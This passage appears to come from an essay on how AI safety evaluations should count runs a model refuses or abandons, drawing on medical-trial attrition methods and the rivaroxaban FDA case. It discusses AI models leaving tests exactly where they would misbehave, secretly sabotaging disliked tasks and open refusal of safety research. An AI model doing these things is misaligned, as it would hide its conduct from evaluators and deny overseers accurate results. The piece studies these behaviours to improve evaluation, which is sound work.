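Filling gaps with the most common result would also be a poor choice for a test of rare misbehaviour. In the invented test, good behaviour is the most common result for both types of work, so this method would mark all 80 withdrawn runs as clean and give 3%, the same as setting *k* to zero.

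Other benchmarks score a refusal as a failure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents for computer security, does this for a set of hacking challenges and publishes the refusal rate separately. Readers can then see how much of a low score might come from unwillingness, though not how the agent would have done if it had tried. *MemRiskBench* (2026), which tests for risks in agents that work over long periods, also counts refusals as failures by default. For two of its risk types, refusing is the safe response, so it publishes a second set of scores in which those refusals count as passes.

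None of these benchmarks treats a refusal as evidence about the missing result. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* simulates data that are missing not at random, but it doesn't treat refusals that way.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, come closest to treating refusals as informative. They tested whether rewording the instructions changes the verdicts of 25 language models acting as graders. One of them, a Claude Sonnet model, declined 24.7% of its calls in a task using medical research passages, while 23 of the others never declined. Such refusals can affect safety tests too, because a grader that refuses to read a disturbing transcript leaves a finished run without a result.

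Bellibatlu and colleagues state that the missing verdicts are not missing at random. Rewording can change whether a grader answers, so analyzing only the answered items means selecting them partly by the effect being measured. They therefore report one figure using only the items that every grader answered, another counting each refusal as a disagreement, and worst-case bounds alongside the main estimate. They don't model why the grader refused, and they warn that the bounds are wide where refusals are common.

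## Judging how far a safety claim survives, and reporting it

Most people who rely on a safety test, such as regulators, customers and company boards, never see the transcripts. They get a report with a sentence or two of conclusions and have to decide how much to believe. The same 80 withdrawals can barely affect one conclusion and make another worthless, so it matters exactly what the report claims.

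### "We did not observe it"

Suppose the testers had found no misbehaviour in the 120 finished runs. "We did not observe misbehaviour" would then be true however many runs the system had withdrawn from. But many readers will take it to mean that the system doesn't misbehave, even though the testers only watched it do the work it was willing to finish.

A small follow-up can restore much of the claim. Suppose the testers pick 20 of the 80 withdrawn runs at random, get all of them to finish and find nothing wrong. If 10 or more of the 80 were bad, a random sample of 20 would miss them all less than 5% of the time, so the testers can be 95% confident that at most 9 were bad. This lowers the upper limit on bad runs from 40% of the 200 runs to 4.5%, provided that getting the system to continue didn't change its behaviour.

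The opposite claim is much sturdier. If the testers confirm one case of sabotage, no number of withdrawals can undo it.

### "The rate is below x"

This claim covers the withdrawn runs as well as the finished ones, so, sampling error aside, it holds if the top of the worst-case range is below *x*. In the original invented test, with 6 bad runs, the top is 43%, so a claim of "no more than 10%" needs an added assumption. The report should include that assumption and its tipping point, which was uncomfortably close in that test.

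Following up a random 20 of the 80 withdrawn runs can support this claim too, but only if all 20 are clean. A limit of 10% allows 20 bad runs, and the testers have already seen 6. If the sample is clean, there could still be 9 bad runs among the 80, for a total of 15, or 7.5%. If one run in the sample is bad, there could be 15 among the 80, for a total of 21, or 10.5%, which is over the limit. A tester who expects to find one or two bad runs should follow up more than 20.

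### "This model is safer than the last"

If a developer changes which tasks a model refuses, the published misbehaviour rate will change even if the model behaves the same way on the tasks it attempts. Suppose two versions of a model each face 100 routine tasks and 100 tasks they dislike. Both versions misbehave in 2% of the routine tasks they attempt and 20% of the disliked ones they attempt. The earlier version refuses 80 of the disliked tasks and the later one refuses 10.

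| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks finished | 100 | 100 |
| — Misbehaviour | 2 | 2 |
| Disliked tasks finished | 20 | 90 |
| — Misbehaviour | 4 | 18 |
| Misbehaviour in all finished runs | 6 of 120 (5%) | 20 of 190 (10.5%) |

The misbehaviour rate has doubled, though the later version is no more likely to misbehave in any task it accepts. If the versions had been released in the opposite order, the developer could have announced that it had halved misbehaviour. Anyone comparing models across the UK AI Security Institute's two rounds of sabotage tests has to allow for this, because refusals nearly disappeared in the second round.

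Weighting the finished runs back to the original mix of tasks gives 11% for both versions. The estimate for the earlier version rests on only 20 disliked tasks, so running each of those scenarios several times would make it more precise. As before, the weighting assumes that outcomes are missing at random within each type of task.

Still, of every 200 tasks a company hands to the later version, 20 end in misbehaviour, up from 6 with the earlier one. The developer therefore has to say whether "safer" refers to the model's conduct when it goes ahead with a task or to the results that users will get.

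A comparison between two versions of an AI system can survive heavy withdrawal in one case. Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance* (2019), a manual for people who review medical trials, explains that an odds ratio can be right even when both of the rates behind it are wrong. (The odds are the number of bad outcomes divided by the number of good ones.) Suppose one version would misbehave in 20 of 200 runs and another in 40 of 200, and both withdraw from 60% of the runs in which they would have misbehaved and 20% of the rest. The first version finishes 8 bad runs and 144 good ones, and the second finishes 16 bad and 128 good. The second version's odds of misbehaving are 2.25 times the first's, the same as if both had finished every run. This works only if both versions withdraw in the same way, and new versions often withdraw differently.

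### "The danger threshold was not reached"

Some developers decide in advance how capable a model must be at, say, hacking before they add stronger safeguards. A model that withdraws from tasks can score below such a threshold even if its ability is above it. Suppose the threshold is half of 40 hacking tasks, and a model solves 16, fails 12 and refuses 12. If the refusals count as failures, it scores 40% and doesn't trigger the safeguards. But it might have solved up to 28 of the tasks, or 70%, if it had attempted them all, so the test can't establish whether it is below the threshold. If it had refused only 3 tasks and solved the same 16, its best possible score would have been 19, and the claim that it is below the threshold would hold.

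Again, the opposite conclusion is safer, because a model that solves 21 tasks has reached the threshold regardless of how it would have done on the rest.

The best fix is to test a version of the model that refuses very little, or to use harmless tasks that need the same skills. A developer could also argue that refusals are a real obstacle to a criminal, so the product is below the threshold even if the model isn't. This claim about safeguards needs a test in which people try hard to get past the refusals.

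### Four questions borrowed from medicine

Reviewers of medical evidence routinely judge missing outcomes in finished trials, and many use a tool called RoB 2 ("risk of bias"). Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, provides the guidance for it. In the section on missing data, the reviewer answers up to four questions, which are easy to adapt to AI safety tests.

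| About a medical trial | About an AI test | The 5% in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Do the researchers have outcomes for all, or nearly all, participants? | Did the testers see the behaviour they were testing for in nearly all the runs they started? | No, 80 of 200 are missing |
| Is there evidence that missing outcomes did not bias the result? | Does the result hold under plausible assumptions about the withdrawn runs? | No |
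| Could the chance of a missing outcome depend on what the outcome was? | Could the system have left for reasons connected with misbehaviour? | Yes |
| Is it likely that it did? | Is it likely that it did? | Yes |

A "yes" to either of the first two questions, or a "no" to the third, means a low risk of bias. A "no" to the fourth means "some concerns", and a "yes" or a lack of information means high risk. Treating a lack of information as high risk puts the burden on the tester, which seems right for AI as well, because the tester could have kept better records.

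Cochrane's guidance treats outcome data as available for "nearly all" participants when the missing outcomes, whatever they were, couldn't have made an important difference. For yes-or-no outcomes, the bias must be small if observed events far outnumber missing participants. A safety test that finds no misbehaviour has no observed events, so it can't pass this way if there are any withdrawals, and the reader has to compare the number of withdrawals with the margin in the claim. Filled-in values also count as missing, so a tester who imputes 80 of 200 results has only 120 outcomes. If a trial report doesn't give the number of missing outcomes, the usual judgement is high risk of bias, and many AI safety reports would be judged high risk for that reason alone.

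The guidance lists several grounds for answering "yes" to the last question. For example, the reasons for leaving may be connected with the outcome, or such patients may be well known to drop out when they are doing badly. Two of the grounds apply when the trial's groups differ in how many people left or in why they left. A test of one system has no second group, but the tester can compare types of work. In the invented test, the system withdrew far more often from safety research, which was also the riskier work.

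Reviewers judge each result separately. The 5% is at high risk of bias. The 8.9% from weighting is better, since a reviewer may answer "no" to the last question if the analysis accounts for whatever links withdrawal to the outcome. Type of work probably doesn't account for all of that link, though. The 13% from following up a random 20 of the withdrawn runs could count as low risk of bias, because chance decided which of those runs stayed unseen, but it is still imprecise.

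Two reviewers may well disagree about what is "likely". *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* criticizes the lack of a numerical definition for terms such as "balanced" missing data. We'd therefore want AI testers to publish their answers and reasons, so that readers can change an answer and see how it affects the conclusion.

### Is 20% too much?

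Cochrane rejects the cut-offs that medical reviewers have traditionally used to judge bias from missing data, which treat less than 5% missing as small and more than 20% as large. In its example, outcomes are missing for 100 of 1,000 patients (10%), and 18 of the other 900 died, or 2%. If 20 of the missing patients died, the true death rate is 3.8%, nearly double.

Estimates of rare misbehaviour are even more sensitive to withdrawals. If a system withdraws from 10 of 200 runs and misbehaves in 2 of the other 190, the published rate is 1.1%. If it would have misbehaved in 5 of the 10, the rate across all 200 runs would be 3.5%. But if a system misbehaves in 60 of 150 finished runs and withdraws from another 50, its rate across all 200 is at least 30%, whatever it would have done in those 50.

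Researchers have also looked for the effect of dropout in published trials. They take many reviews, each covering several trials of one treatment, and check whether trials with a given flaw show larger benefits than the others. The result is a ratio of odds ratios, where 1 means no difference on average and a value below 1 means the flawed trials look more favourable to the treatment. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, collected 24 such studies, ten of which examined attrition.

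One large study, BRANDO, compared trials that lost more than 20% of their participants with those that lost fewer. It found no clear effect overall (ratio 1.07, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.25), and none for deaths or subjective outcomes separately. Another study compared trials that reported a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis with those that reported an ordinary one. Researchers use the label loosely, but it usually means that they left out some of the people they had randomised. The trials with modified analyses exaggerated the benefit (ratio 0.80, 0.69 to 0.94).

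These results are compatible because the first study counted missing people, while the second identified trials whose researchers had decided whom to exclude. Trials with modified analyses may have had other weaknesses, though the study adjusted for several. The 20% comparison is also crude, because a trial that lost 19% of its patients counts as low-attrition. Page and colleagues didn't average the attrition results, since the studies defined attrition differently and their results went in different directions.

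The 1.07 figure is poor support for ignoring withdrawals in AI tests because it comes from two-group trials, which have some protection against dropout that a typical safety test lacks. The 0.80 figure is closer to what happens when a tester starts 200 runs, drops the refusals and still reports a 200-run test.

### How missing patients hurt a drug application

Drug regulators have had to make this kind of judgement. Johnson & Johnson wanted American approval to sell rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, to people who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency. Its ATLAS trial of more than 15,000 patients found that the drug reduced a combined count of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, though it increased bleeding. But 15.5% of the patients left the study early, and there were more than 1,000 patients for whom the company didn't know at the end whether they were alive.

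FDA reviewer Karen Hicks recommended approval. Her colleague Thomas Marciniak argued that follow-up was incomplete for about 12% of patients, while the groups typically differed by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, as MDedge's *Rivaroxaban's ACS Claim Faces Data Quality Hurdle* reports. The company replied with what amounts to a tipping point, saying that the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among rivaroxaban patients after they stopped treatment would have had to double to overturn the result. According to Pink Sheet's *ATLAS Data Not Strong Enough To Support Xarelto's Use In ACS* (2012), the FDA's advisers voted 6–4 against approval, with one abstention.

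The losses may have been selective. Sanjay Kaul, one of the advisers, explained in CardioExchange's *Missing Data And The ATLAS ACS 2-TIMI 51 Trial* (2013) that patients who left because the drug made them bleed might also have been at risk of the clots it was meant to prevent. Losing them would make the drug look better than it was.

The company then tried to trace the 1,338 missing patients and learned what had happened to 843 of them, of whom 37 had died, according to the company statement in NEJM's *FDA Again Rejects ACS Indication for Rivaroxaban* (2013). The company said the benefit held up. Citeline's *Recapturing Missing Vital Status Not Enough To Rescue Xarelto ACS Claim* reports that the advisers thought the new data added little and slightly weakened the result on deaths. The 843 were the patients the company could trace, not a random sample, and it still knew nothing about the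 other 495. In January 2014 the advisers voted 10–0 against, again with one abstention, and the next month the FDA refused the application for the third time.

Rivaroxaban faced other objections besides missing data. Kaul also objected that the two doses seemed to work in different ways and that one trial wasn't persuasive enough. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Advisory Panel Votes Against Approving Rivaroxaban for Patients With ACS* (2014) gives the risk of bleeding as the reason for an earlier refusal. Missing data also don't always lead to refusal. The FDA approved another heart drug, ticagrelor, in 2011 despite similar complaints from Marciniak. Medthority's *CHMP recommends Xarelto (Bayer) for prevention of atherosclerotic events after ACS* (2013) reports that in March 2013 the European regulator's committee, citing the same trial, recommended approving rivaroxaban for a higher-risk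 group of these patients.

Marciniak's comparison is a quick and useful check for AI developers too. If one model beats another by 2 points and 12% of the runs are missing, the ranking is fragile. A tipping point won't persuade people who can imagine the missing cases being bad enough to reverse the result. Investigating withdrawals afterward is also a weak substitute for planning. In Cardiovascular Business' *ATLAS shrugged off*, the biostatistician Thomas Fleming said of the trial that researchers should plan how to follow up withdrawals when they write the protocol.

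### Could a system leave exactly where it would fail?

Cochrane warns that worst-case analyses may not be informative about the most plausible scenarios. That is fair for patients, because few people leave a trial to spoil its result, but an AI system might do so. Models often write that they may be in a test, and a system that recognises one could leave only the runs in which it would otherwise misbehave. The system would then have chosen which runs were finished, and the 43% in the invented test would be closer to the truth than the 5%.

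For this to happen, leaving has to be the system's best option, and often it isn't. A system that wants to pass a propensity test can do the work honestly while someone is watching. One that wants to look weak in a capability test can give wrong answers, which attract less attention than a refusal. Leaving makes most sense for a system that doesn't want the work done well but expects to get caught if it does it badly. Such cases are narrow, but one could be a model that dislikes the values it has to train into its successor.

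Testers could look for strategic withdrawal by building pairs of scenarios that are identical except that only one offers a chance to misbehave. A system that objects to the topic should withdraw from both about equally often. If it withdraws from 40 of 100 runs with the opportunity and 15 of 100 without it, the opportunity accounts for about 25 withdrawals. Testers should follow up those 25 runs first, though they wouldn't prove bad intent, since an honest system might notice the opportunity and suspect a trap.

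The strongest argument against treating every refusal as a failure is that open refusals are visible. If a developer trains the system never to refuse, it might still object to the same 80 tasks and deliberately do them all badly. The grader might catch only 8 of these. The report would then show 14 bad runs out of 200, or 7%, when the real number was 86. Because no data would be missing, nobody would calculate a worst-case range.

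If developers were scored on the top of the worst-case range, they would be tempted to train away refusals, since that is the easiest way to lower it. I'd use the worst case to limit what a developer may claim when a mistake would be disastrous, but I wouldn't use it as a training target or in rankings.

### Is a refusal good news?

Some people go further and find refusals reassuring, because a system that objects openly has less need to cheat. This view has some merit, since a refused task does no direct harm, and in the simulated AI company described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 interfered with the work openly but never in secret.

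A refusal is reassuring only to the extent that honest systems refuse more often than deceptive ones. Suppose 10% of systems would secretly sabotage work they disliked. If honest systems refuse such work 50% of the time and saboteurs refuse it 10% of the time, a refusal lowers the chance that a system is a saboteur from 10% to about 2%. If both refuse equally often, the chance stays at 10%. Nobody has good estimates of these rates, and a deceptive system could learn to refuse occasionally in order to look honest.

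Even the favourable version describes only the system's general character, not what the system would do if a user reworded the request until it agreed. Refusing useful safety research is also a drawback in itself.

### A checklist for the report

A report on a test with withdrawals should include:

- The question the test was meant to answer, the rule for counting withdrawals, and whether the testers chose that rule before the first run.
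- The number of runs started, finished, withdrawn, blocked by a filter and lost to technical faults, for each type of work and each version of the system.
- The definition of a withdrawal and the method of finding them, including any check of runs marked as finished.
- When the system left and what reasons it gave.
- Any reminders, rewinding, rewording, replacement runs or modified versions of the system.
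- The misbehaviour rate with its denominator, next to the worst-case range.
- The assumption behind any adjusted figure, and how far it can fail before the conclusion changes.
- The results of any follow-up, how the testers chose the runs, and how many are still unknown.
- For a comparison of models, the withdrawal rate of each and the result on scenarios that both finish.
- A main claim that mentions the withdrawals, such as "We found misbehaviour in 6 of 120 finished runs; the system withdrew from another 80."
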